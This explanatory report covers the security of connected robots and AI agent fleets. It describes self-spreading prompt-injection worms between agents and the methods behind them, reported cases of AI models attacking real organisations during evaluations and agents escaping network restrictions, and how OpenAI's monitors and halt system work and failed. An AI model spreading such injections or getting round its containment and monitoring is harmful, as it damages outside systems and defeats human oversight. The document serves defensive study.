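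In 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least. Add-on packages that one agent recommended to another succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In tests that allowed up to five transfers in a row, worms in packages averaged 4.8 transfers and those in direct messages averaged 3.0. Each agent rewrote the direct message, and the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative along the way.

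That natural decay may not last. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used AI models to search for wording that survives summarising and paraphrasing, and the wording they found kept its effect better than ordinary wording. They produced chains of three infections in each of the three agent programs they tested, with no human action after the first message. A chain could also cross from one program to another, so using different agent software didn't stop it. But their comparison of models covered only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were already old and followed the planted text every time. Newer models resist ordinary prompt injection much better, so these success rates probably overstate the risk for an operator using a newer model.

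A worm can also spread by persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave teams of six agents a programming project and told one agent on each team to promote a cause, such as whale protection or AI rule over humans. This agent could only send messages. Another AI model had refined the promoting agent's instructions over many rounds to make them spread. An agent counted as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end.

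The harmless causes spread on nearly all the models tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In a separate test, agents met briefly and lost their short-term memory between meetings. According to 量子位's *啧，A社实验在Agent之间传播“思维病毒”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, some of the ideas survived 20 transfers in a row, and some mutated versions spread better than the originals.

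The two experiments produced different results on how much a warning helps. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of safety rules published by OpenClaw users, and even the strictest only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Differences between the attacks may explain most of the gap. An agent can recognise a sermon about whales as an attempt to convert it, but the OpenClaw worm looked like routine setup instructions and could try again after a refusal. Once the worm was in the configuration file, the agent also read it alongside the safety rules and gave both the same authority.

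*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, found self-copying prompts in the company's own models in June 2026 and that OpenAI disclosed them in September. In one simulation, hidden text in an e-mail told the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole e-mail, so the reply carried the hidden text to the next recipient. Other versions copied themselves into files, and one got an agent to delete a folder of reports before making the copy. OpenAI's examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of infected agents.

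None of these studies reports an outbreak among agents in ordinary use. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found nothing that spread reliably on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI now includes self-copying prompts in the attacks it uses for training, and that it expects its future models to resist them better.

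### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R₀, to describe how easily a disease spreads. For machines, R₀ is the average number of others that one infected machine infects before somebody repairs it, when all the others are still vulnerable. An outbreak dies out if R₀ is below 1, because each round of infections is smaller than the last. If R₀ is above 1, the outbreak can grow until vulnerable machines start to run out.

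Take a fleet in which any machine is equally likely to meet any other, and in which a repaired machine can't catch the worm again. Let z be the share of the fleet that the worm eventually infects. The average machine receives R₀z infecting contacts over the whole outbreak, and the chance that it happens to receive none is about exp(−R₀z). Since the machines that receive none are the ones that escape,

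1 − z = exp(−R₀z)

With R₀ = 2, the solution is z ≈ 0.80, so about 80% of the fleet catches the worm. (An outbreak can also fizzle out by luck at the start, which happens about one time in five at this R₀.)

Protecting some of the machines helps the others as well. If a share p is immune, an infected machine infects only R₀(1 − p) others on average. The outbreak can't take off once this falls to 1, which requires

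p = 1 − 1/R₀

or half of the fleet when R₀ = 2. An operator therefore doesn't need a perfect defence against a worm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* warns that existing defences make each transfer less likely to succeed without making it impossible, but this can still be enough if it brings R₀ below 1.

For agents, R₀ is hard to determine. Zhang and colleagues assume that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle of interaction. At the success rates they measured, it infects between 2.0 and 4.2 of them per cycle, and they label these figures R₀. But an infected agent can keep infecting others in later cycles. Zhang and colleagues assume that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. Over the whole infection, R₀ is at least 21 by their own calculation, and operators would have to protect at least 95% of the agents instead of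 half.

Their model also covers the case where cleaned agents can be reinfected because the operator deleted the worm's text but didn't fix the weakness. In that case, the worm never dies out. In their projection for 40,000 agents, about 95% are infected at any time, even with the most resistant model. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, between 37% and 58% would still be infected. These projections use laboratory success rates and assume that agents mix freely. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly, because other messages in a chat channel would distract the agents and a person might notice the strange requests.

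### Why a compromised back end is different

The Romo flaw made possible a kind of attack that the epidemic model doesn't describe. All 7,000 vacuums were connected to the same servers, so Azdoufal's program didn't need one vacuum to infect the next. An intruder on those servers can reach every machine in one step, whatever R₀ is, and machines that reject the intruder's commands don't protect the ones that accept them. The table compares the two routes for a fleet of 1,000 machines, assuming that a worm with R₀ = 2 has taken hold where it can.

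| Machines protected | Machines a worm eventually infects | Machines a compromised back end can control |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 800 | 1,000 |
| 250 | about 440 | 750 |
| 400 | about 190 | 600 |
| 500 | a few | 500 |

In the third row, protecting 400 machines also keeps the worm from infecting most of the 600 unprotected ones. When an attack comes through the back end, protecting one machine does not protect any others.

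An operator may also have less time to respond to an intruder in the back end than to a worm that spreads from machine to machine. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles its new infections each round will have infected 63 machines after five rounds. If each round takes an hour, the operator has five hours to notice the outbreak before it reaches that size. An intruder in the back end can prepare quietly and then command the whole fleet within seconds, so the operator may not get a small outbreak as a warning.

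A flaw in a company's servers can be easier to fix than one in its robots, though. DJI fixed its flaw by changing its own servers. To stop a Bluetooth worm, Unitree would have had to update every robot, including those that were switched off or that the worm had already altered. Makris warned that an attacker could block updates without the owner knowing.

### How the defences work on each route

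Separate keys for each device would have prevented the first step in the lawnmower attack, because one machine's login details would not have worked for the whole fleet. They would also have made a Unitree worm much harder to build, since one robot's key would not give access to another. But DJI already gave each vacuum its own token, and this didn't help because the server never checked which devices a token covered. Even proper token checks would not stop an intruder who had taken over the server itself. Separate keys also do little against agent worms, because a worm's message comes from another agent that is allowed to send it.

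Dividing a network limits both routes. If an operator splits 1,000 machines into ten unconnected groups of 100, a worm with R₀ = 2 infects about 80 machines in one group instead of about 800 across the fleet. An intruder in one group's back end can command only 100 machines, unless an administrator's password works for all ten groups. But the division has to cover every link. Putting a Unitree robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network would not have stopped an attack over Bluetooth, so Mayoral-Vilches recommended turning off Bluetooth too.

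The layout of an agent team has a similar effect. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the missionary contact only one teammate, who could then contact the rest, the ideas seldom got past that teammate. The researchers had bred these ideas in teams where the missionary could reach everyone, so an attacker who bred them for the longer route might spread them further. When Zha and Wang switched off messaging, the worm stayed in the first agent but couldn't spread. But agents that can't exchange messages can't work together, which is often the reason for having several.

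Limits on fleet-wide commands are meant to contain attacks through the back end. A rule that no account may contact more than 20 machines an hour would have stretched Azdoufal's nine minutes to about two weeks for 7,000 vacuums, and the first refused request could have alerted DJI. The rule must cover reading data as well as sending commands, because an intruder can do harm just by watching a camera feed. It must also run where the intruder can't change it, such as on the machines or in a separate system. But emergencies sometimes require a message to the whole fleet, as in San Francisco's blackout. An operator could exempt stop commands, but an intruder could then use them to stop every robotaxi in traffic.

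Limiting how many others an agent can contact also helps against agent worms. At Zhang and colleagues' average success rate of 63%, an infected agent that contacts five others per cycle infects about three of them. If its software lets it contact only one, it infects an average of 0.63 per cycle. The outbreak still grows if agents stay infected for many cycles, so operators also need to clean them quickly. The researchers projected that a limit of one contact per cycle would stop the worm if operators cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, but not if they cleaned 5%.

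Signing software keeps out programs that an attacker has altered only if the machine checks the signature. IOActive describes a window-cleaning robot that accepted any new software without checking for one. In the Jeep, Miller and Valasek had to replace the software on a chip between the entertainment system and the car's controls, and a signature check could have blocked the replacement. The Unitree flaw, however, was in the maker's own program, so a robot with properly signed software could still have run an attacker's commands.

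For agents, a signature can show who sent a message or published an add-on package, but an infected agent can still sign its messages correctly. When Zhang and colleagues blocked dangerous commands, the agents no longer ran the attacker's commands but kept passing on the worm at nearly the usual rate. The worm stopped only when the researchers confined the agent's tools to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, so that it could not change the agent's real configuration file. OpenClaw already offered this setting, but it was not turned on in any of the 82 readable configuration files they found in public.

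Zha and Wang propose tracking where text came from instead. Their system marks any file an agent writes after reading an outsider's text, and prevents the agent from loading that file later while it can still send messages or change settings. An agent that has just read an outsider's message also temporarily loses those powers. The system blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three agent programs and have not yet published how much it slows agents down.

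## Keeping AI systems isolated

A sandbox stopped the OpenClaw worm by limiting what an infected agent could change. Operators can go further and cut a machine's outside connections, which prevents most of the failures that arrive through a network but also blocks most of the help that a network provides. The first industrial robots were already isolated because they had no outside connections. Isolation is much harder for an AI system that needs outside data to be useful, especially if the system can search for a way out.

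### Air gaps, separate networks and sandboxes

A system has an air gap when it has no network link to the outside. An intruder on another continent can't send commands to a power station's controller if no cable or radio link leads to it, and it's also hard to get stolen data out.

Few operators can avoid exchanging data entirely, so many settle for network separation. They divide their computers into zones and put firewalls between them that let through only approved traffic. A car factory might let its robot cells send production counts to the office and block everything in the other direction. Because people make mistakes in firewall rules, some plants instead use a data diode, an optical link with only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. No wrong setting can make it carry data backwards.

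A sandbox usually protects everything outside it from the program inside, whereas the air gap around a power station protects the equipment inside. Engineers give the program a few files and tools and often run it in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. If the program then deletes everything it can reach, the files on the real computer are unaffected.

| Measure | What it should stop | What usually still crosses |
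|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Remote commands and stolen data | Laptops, drives and people |
| Firewall between zones | An intrusion spreading from one zone to the next | Approved traffic, including anything harmful in it |
| Data diode | Any message in the blocked direction | Data in the permitted direction |
| Sandbox | A program damaging its host computer or reaching others | The files and tools the program needs for its task |

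### Links that people overlook

Suppose a food factory has a packing robot with no internet connection. Once a month, a technician plugs in a laptop to back up the robot's program and install software fixes. The rest of the time, the laptop is on the office network and receives e-mail. Malicious code can therefore spread from the internet to the laptop, and then to the robot when the technician next plugs it in, up to a month later. The robot isn't fully isolated, though it is safer without a direct connection because an intruder can't control it live.

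Removable drives create the same kind of delayed link. Radio links, such as Bluetooth in the Unitree robots, are easier to miss because they have no cable.

Software that supports several systems is perhaps the hardest link to notice. Two sandboxes may have no direct connection but use the same server to install programs or store logs. That server links them to each other and, if it has internet access, may link both to the outside. Isolation is therefore a matter of degree. The packing robot is much more isolated than a robotaxi, but less isolated than a Unimate with its program stored on its own magnetic drum.

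### Stuxnet

The best-known attack across an air gap used Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, where industrial controllers ran thousands of centrifuges, the fast-spinning tubes that separate one form of uranium from another. The controllers were pre-programmed and had no internet connection.

Stuxnet could travel on USB drives and then spread through a local network. The security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran. Somebody probably carried the worm from there into the plant, and accounts differ on whether that person knew. Once inside, the worm searched for a particular arrangement of equipment, occasionally changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the changes from the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group,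 estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, around a tenth of those at the plant. The worm had also infected about 100,000 computers worldwide by late September 2010, according to Symantec, but did little damage to them because they didn't control the right equipment.

The air gap still made the attack much harder. The attackers couldn't count on steering the worm once it was inside, so they had to write its instructions in advance, which required detailed knowledge of the plant. Few groups other than governments could have done this. Many experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. But operators who trusted the air gap may have been slower to suspect sabotage when centrifuges began to break. A signature check alone wouldn't have stopped Stuxnet, because parts of it carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from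 two Taiwanese companies.

### AI models that were online by mistake

To test how well a new model can hack, AI developers give it a practice target in a closed environment. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had reached the internet during such exercises and broken into the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August.

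Anthropic says all four prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One outside company had built all the exercises. OpenAI reports a similar mistake by Irregular, one of its testing partners. In that case, the name of a fictional target also happened to match a real web domain.

The four Claude models reacted differently to what they found:

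- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name.
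- An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake. But when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the stop may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It has since revised that explanation. When its researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the environment was real, Mythos 5 continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence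 in ways that justified continuing. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection let the models reach real targets and their own tendencies determined what they did with that access.

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed the open connection until Anthropic found the incident about seven months later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access and found six runs that attacked outside systems, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 500 of those transcripts at random would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing an attack. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

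An easier precaution would be an automatic check before each run. A small program inside the environment would try to contact an outside address, and if it succeeded, the run wouldn't start. This would catch a connection somebody left open by accident, but not one that a model opens later.

### Machines that wait and agents that search

An open connection on a welding robot has no effect until an outsider finds it, because the controller runs its stored path and does not use connections outside its program. The same was true of the controllers at Natanz. Such a machine stays isolated unless a person connects it to something else or carries something to it, so its owner can concentrate on people and what they carry.

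A capable AI agent may look for a way around its isolation on its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be separate communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

An agent can try to get past a barrier simply because it blocks the task, without any wish to be free. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent, training on a search task with a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The four Anthropic incidents are milder in this respect, because the models used a connection that was already open. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Anthropic saw no evidence of a deliberate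 attempt to escape in the first three.

The number of attempts matters as much as the skill of any one agent. Suppose a sandbox has a weakness that a single run has a one in 10,000 chance of finding. With 100 runs, the chance that at least one finds it is about 1%, so a short trial will probably miss it. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 runs and 95% with 30,000. If the agents can also communicate, an agent that finds the weakness can share it with all the others.

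A second barrier helps, but it adds less protection if both barriers have the same fault. For example, an engineer who misunderstands how the network works may well configure both wrongly.

Newer models may be less likely to cross a boundary. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to tell how they would treat a real company. Still, 30% is far too high for an operator to rely on a model's restraint alone.

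### What OpenAI changed

Right after the July attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

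Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI did so because of the attack and because it had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

OpenAI now requires code written by a model to run in a stronger sandbox. It also redesigned its network controls so that compromising one program or support service isn't enough to reach the internet, and it removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These changes were still under way in August, and many Astra workloads had to wait for them.

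After an agent reached a chatbot, OpenAI halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting it had assumed in its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

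In October, OpenAI ended live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту* that these models now train on stored copies and simulations of the web. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access to the live internet.

OpenAI set out the current three-layer arrangement in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and an outer boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI adds monitoring and a central halt system in case the layers fail.

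OpenAI tested the barriers by telling its own strongest models to break through them. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens and found weaknesses. Some were in widely used open-source software, and OpenAI contributed repairs. Other operators benefit from those repairs, but most can't afford a search on that scale and may rely on barriers that a strong model could get through. OpenAI says its monitoring now catches every attempt, but concedes that future models may find unknown weaknesses.

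The models still don't train behind a true air gap. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. The strict rules also apply only during research. Once OpenAI's staff start using a new model for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on filters, monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

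### What isolation costs

An isolated machine gets its security fixes late. If a technician visits every three months, a fix is delayed by about six weeks on average, and longer if the factory can't stop the machine during the visit. The delay matters little while attackers can't reach the machine, but an attacker who does reach it can exploit vulnerabilities that the missing fixes would have closed. The technician also has to bring each fix on a laptop or a drive, which can carry malware onto the machine. Stuxnet spread by a similar route. Operators can reduce this risk by checking every drive on a separate computer first.

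Isolation also cuts the machine off from outside help. A stranded robotaxi with no connection can't get remote assistance, and an isolated delivery robot can't learn from other robots' mistakes.

Isolation makes AI developers' tests less realistic. A shop in a stored copy of the web can't run out of stock or reject a payment. A model may also work out that nothing around it is real and behave differently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access in one test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In a closed environment, the same actions would have been harmless, but weaker evidence of how the model treats real systems. A stored web does let testers repeat a run with the same inputs, because it returns the same page every time.

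Isolation also slows research. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" from its new security standards. Сизов quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said in October that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler wasn't convinced that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone.

OpenAI announced its offline training later that month. It cut off the models' internet access but kept the researchers' access to the data centres, which avoided most of the cost Adler described. But the point about acting alone still applies, because a competitor that leaves its models online saves money and time, while much of the harm from an escaped agent falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

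### Robots that carry their own model

A robot's policy can run in a data centre, on the robot or partly on each. Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind introduced in March 2025, is split between a large model in the cloud and a smaller part on the robot. Google measured a delay of about 250 milliseconds between a camera image and the resulting movement commands. A robot hand moving at one metre a second travels 25 centimetres in that time. The system sends several movements at once, so the motors still get 50 commands a second, but if a child reaches into the hand's path, the robot may not react for a quarter of a second.

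Helix, which the US company Figure introduced in February 2025, runs entirely on computers inside a humanoid robot. One model, with 7 billion weights, interprets the scene and the spoken request seven to nine times a second. A second model, with 80 million weights, adjusts the movements 200 times a second. Because these are update rates and Google's 250 milliseconds is a delay, comparing them doesn't show how much faster Helix reacts. Helix does show that a robot can carry a capable policy without depending on a radio link for each movement.

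Gemini Robotics On-Device, which followed in June 2025, allows a closer comparison because Google also makes a cloud-connected version. In Google's tests, the on-device model performed worse than the cloud-connected one but better than earlier models that ran on the robot. Developers could teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Carolina Parada, the head of robotics at Google DeepMind, recommended it as a starter model or for places with poor connections. Part of the difference in performance is probably due to model size, which is limited because a robot's computer has to share a battery with the motors.

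The local model also lacked one of the full system's safety checks, in which a larger model considers whether a request is safe before the robot acts on it. Google advised developers to add such a check by connecting the robot to an online service, and to use a separate low-level controller to keep the movements safe. A developer who had chosen the local model to stay offline would have to reconnect the robot or build another check.

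Running the model on the robot protects against a lost connection or an overloaded data centre, but it doesn't isolate the robot. If the maker sends new weights over the network, a bad update can still reach every robot overnight. An owner who refuses all updates keeps the policy that was last tested, along with any backdoor or unwanted behaviour the test missed.

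## Supervising, stopping and certifying connected machines

A robot that runs its control policy onboard can keep moving after its connection fails, which may be when someone needs to stop it. A worker beside a caged arm can see the danger and press a stop button. A fleet operator may be in another country, but has records from every machine and can halt hundreds of them with one command.

### What supervisors gain

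Suppose each machine in a fleet of 1,000 has one near miss a year. Someone who looks after a single machine will probably put its near miss down to bad luck. The fleet's operator sees about 19 near misses a week and can check whether they happened on the same street, at the same hour or with the same software version.

Regulators can also use such records if they get them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars, but according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), it knew of cars stranded in traffic only from social media and news reports. Rules adopted that April require companies to report how long a stranded car stood in the road, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once. The last item should help the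 DMV spot common-cause failures.

But the definition covers a stop only if the car was in an active lane and somebody had to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the long stops in San Francisco's blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so the company would not have had to report them under this heading. Companies must also report hard braking, but only for cars with a testing permit, which excludes fleets in full commercial service, where most of the miles are driven.

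A network also lets supervisors restrict machines without switching them off. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead. It can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller area. Such orders are practical because the operator can change the limits for every car from its back end.

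### What they lose

A person standing next to a robot can smell burning, hear a shout or see a child behind the machine. A remote supervisor knows only what the sensors pick up and the link carries. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, although anyone on the pavement could have seen that it had to stay still.

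The investigation also showed that a regulator that gets its evidence from the operator can miss whatever the operator leaves out. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging.

It can also be hard to tell who made a decision. Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital stops at a fire door. The hospital owns the robot, one company built it, another trained its policy, a third supplies the map, and a remote assistant has just advised it to wait. Any of them might have caused the problem, and each may have assumed that another was watching for it. By contrast, when a caged robot was in manual mode, only the person holding the pendant could start a movement.

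### Emergency stop and remote halt

An industrial robot's emergency stop usually depends on very little software. Current flows through closed contacts behind the button and keeps the motors' power supply switched on. Pressing the button opens the contacts, which cuts the power and engages the brakes. A broken wire has the same effect. Some robots first brake under power, which can be quicker or gentler, and then cut the power.

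To stop a machine remotely, a person or a monitoring program sends a command over the network. The back end checks that the sender has permission, and the machine's own software then has to receive the command and carry it out.

| | Hard-wired emergency stop | Remote halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | Anyone within reach of the button | Authorised staff, a monitoring program or an intruder with their access |
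| How fast it acts | Cuts power in a fraction of a second; a heavy arm may need about a second to come to rest | Seconds at best, after someone or something has noticed the problem |
| Without a connection | Works | Fails, unless the machine stops by itself when it loses contact |
| Triggered by mistake | One machine or cell stops | Anything from one machine to the whole fleet stops |
| Triggered by an attacker | The attacker has to be there | The attacker can be anywhere and may stop every machine |

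The delay matters most for machines that move. A car at 40 mph covers more than 600 metres in 35 seconds, so a remote halt can prevent later collisions but not one that is about to happen.

False alarms are a bigger problem with a remote halt because they can affect more machines. If each machine's monitor gives a false alarm once in ten years, a fleet of 1,000 has one every three or four days. That is tolerable if only the affected machine stops, but if any alarm stopped the whole fleet, all 1,000 machines would stop that often.

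Turning off the software doesn't necessarily stop a vehicle. In October 2021, a rounding error caused a diagnostic program in a Pony.ai test car to detect a location mismatch that didn't exist. The program shut down the automated driving system, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Cutting the power makes a welding arm safe in most situations, but a moving car needs a working controller to bring it to a stop.

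### OpenAI's monitors and central halt

AI agents have no motors to disconnect, and there may be too many of them for people to watch. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The company therefore uses software to monitor its models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning.

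OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This default is sensible because a team that had to prove the danger first might argue for hours while the agent continued.

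The company estimated in August 2026 that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. A fence around a robot is mostly a one-off expense, but the expense of monitoring grows with every hour the agents work. A smaller operator may therefore be tempted to check only a sample.

The halt is much faster than the alert. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not the researcher who wrote a program included a stop function. The delay occurs because the computers briefly store the result of their last permission check, according to 日本時事新聞, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

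If an alert takes the full 30 minutes and the teams use all of their allotted time, the agent stops after about an hour. The 35-second halt accounts for only 1% of that. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take more than 360 actions before it stopped, and 1,000 such agents would take more than 360,000. Faster detection and decisions would therefore help far more than a faster halt.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September. The alert came within 15 minutes, half the target time, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

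OpenAI has some evidence that its monitors are improving. It replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the company already knew about these cases, so the test is weaker evidence about misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

Control Room also stops the models if it breaks down itself, much like the switch on a teach pendant, which allows movement only while somebody holds it. This rule suits research, where an unnecessary stop wastes only time and money. But robotaxis that stopped whenever they lost contact with the back end could block a city's roads, as may have happened in Wuhan.

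### The buses in the mountain

In 2025, the public transport company for the Oslo region tested whether a manufacturer could stop a bus remotely. It took two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL, to an isolated site inside a mountain.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus can't receive software over the network, but the Yutong bus can, through a Romanian SIM card. This gives Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras on both buses had no internet connection.

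This finding concerns what the connection makes possible. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus this way, and ScandAsia notes that Ruter stressed the lack of evidence. Some news reports were less careful. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", omitting "in theory" from that sentence.

Yutong called remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the vehicle's controls. The disagreement may partly be over what counts as remote control, since cutting the power to a bus is different from steering it. But Ruter found remote access to the power system, and Yutong's assurances about its updates don't limit what could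 be sent over the connection.

Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. Before the platform's provider fixed them, an intruder might have exploited them without Yutong's knowledge, so buying from a trusted maker would not remove the risk.

Ruter's buses are fairly easy to protect because their critical systems have only one link to the outside. Removing the SIM card cuts a bus off immediately, Bus-News reports. The bus also loses remote updates and diagnostics, and a mechanic has to visit each vehicle. Ruter is introducing a less drastic measure that delays incoming signals so staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. It expects this to become harder with the next generation of buses, whose systems will be more closely connected.

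### A certificate for last year's machine

A certificate usually records that a particular design met certain requirements when tested. That works well for a fence, a brake or a stored program, but a connected machine can receive a new policy the week after it is sold. If its policy were updated as often as Cursor releases coding models, once every five hours, the certificate would be about 1,750 versions out of date after a year. Certifying the machine alone also leaves out the maps, back-end settings and remote assistants that influence its behavior.

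Testing every version from the beginning would be slow and would delay security fixes. Regulators can instead inspect how a company develops and releases updates, which takes less work but doesn't establish that any particular update is safe. They can also require new approval only for important changes. In practice, the manufacturer usually decides which changes are important, because it knows the software best, but it also has a reason to call a change minor.

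OpenAI has proposed something closer to continuous certification for its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but accepts that this is difficult because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The guidelines are the company's own, so an outside inspector has no power to enforce them.

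### Rules for robots and other products

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision has one part for the robot and another for the cell it works in. The revision states more explicitly how reliable safety functions must be, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and it includes no method for testing a learned policy that changes after installation.

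The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Under it, connecting a machine to another device, including a remote one, must not create a hazard, and control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. The machine must log interventions in its safety software and new versions of that software, and keep the log for five years. Mobile machines that work autonomously need a supervisory function, which may only let a person remotely stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position.

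The regulation also covers changes made after a machine is sold. If somebody alters a machine in a way its maker didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protective measures, the machine may have to be assessed again. Whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's duties. The original risk assessment is supposed to cover updates and learning that the maker planned, which gives makers a reason to plan ahead, but also to describe their plans broadly.

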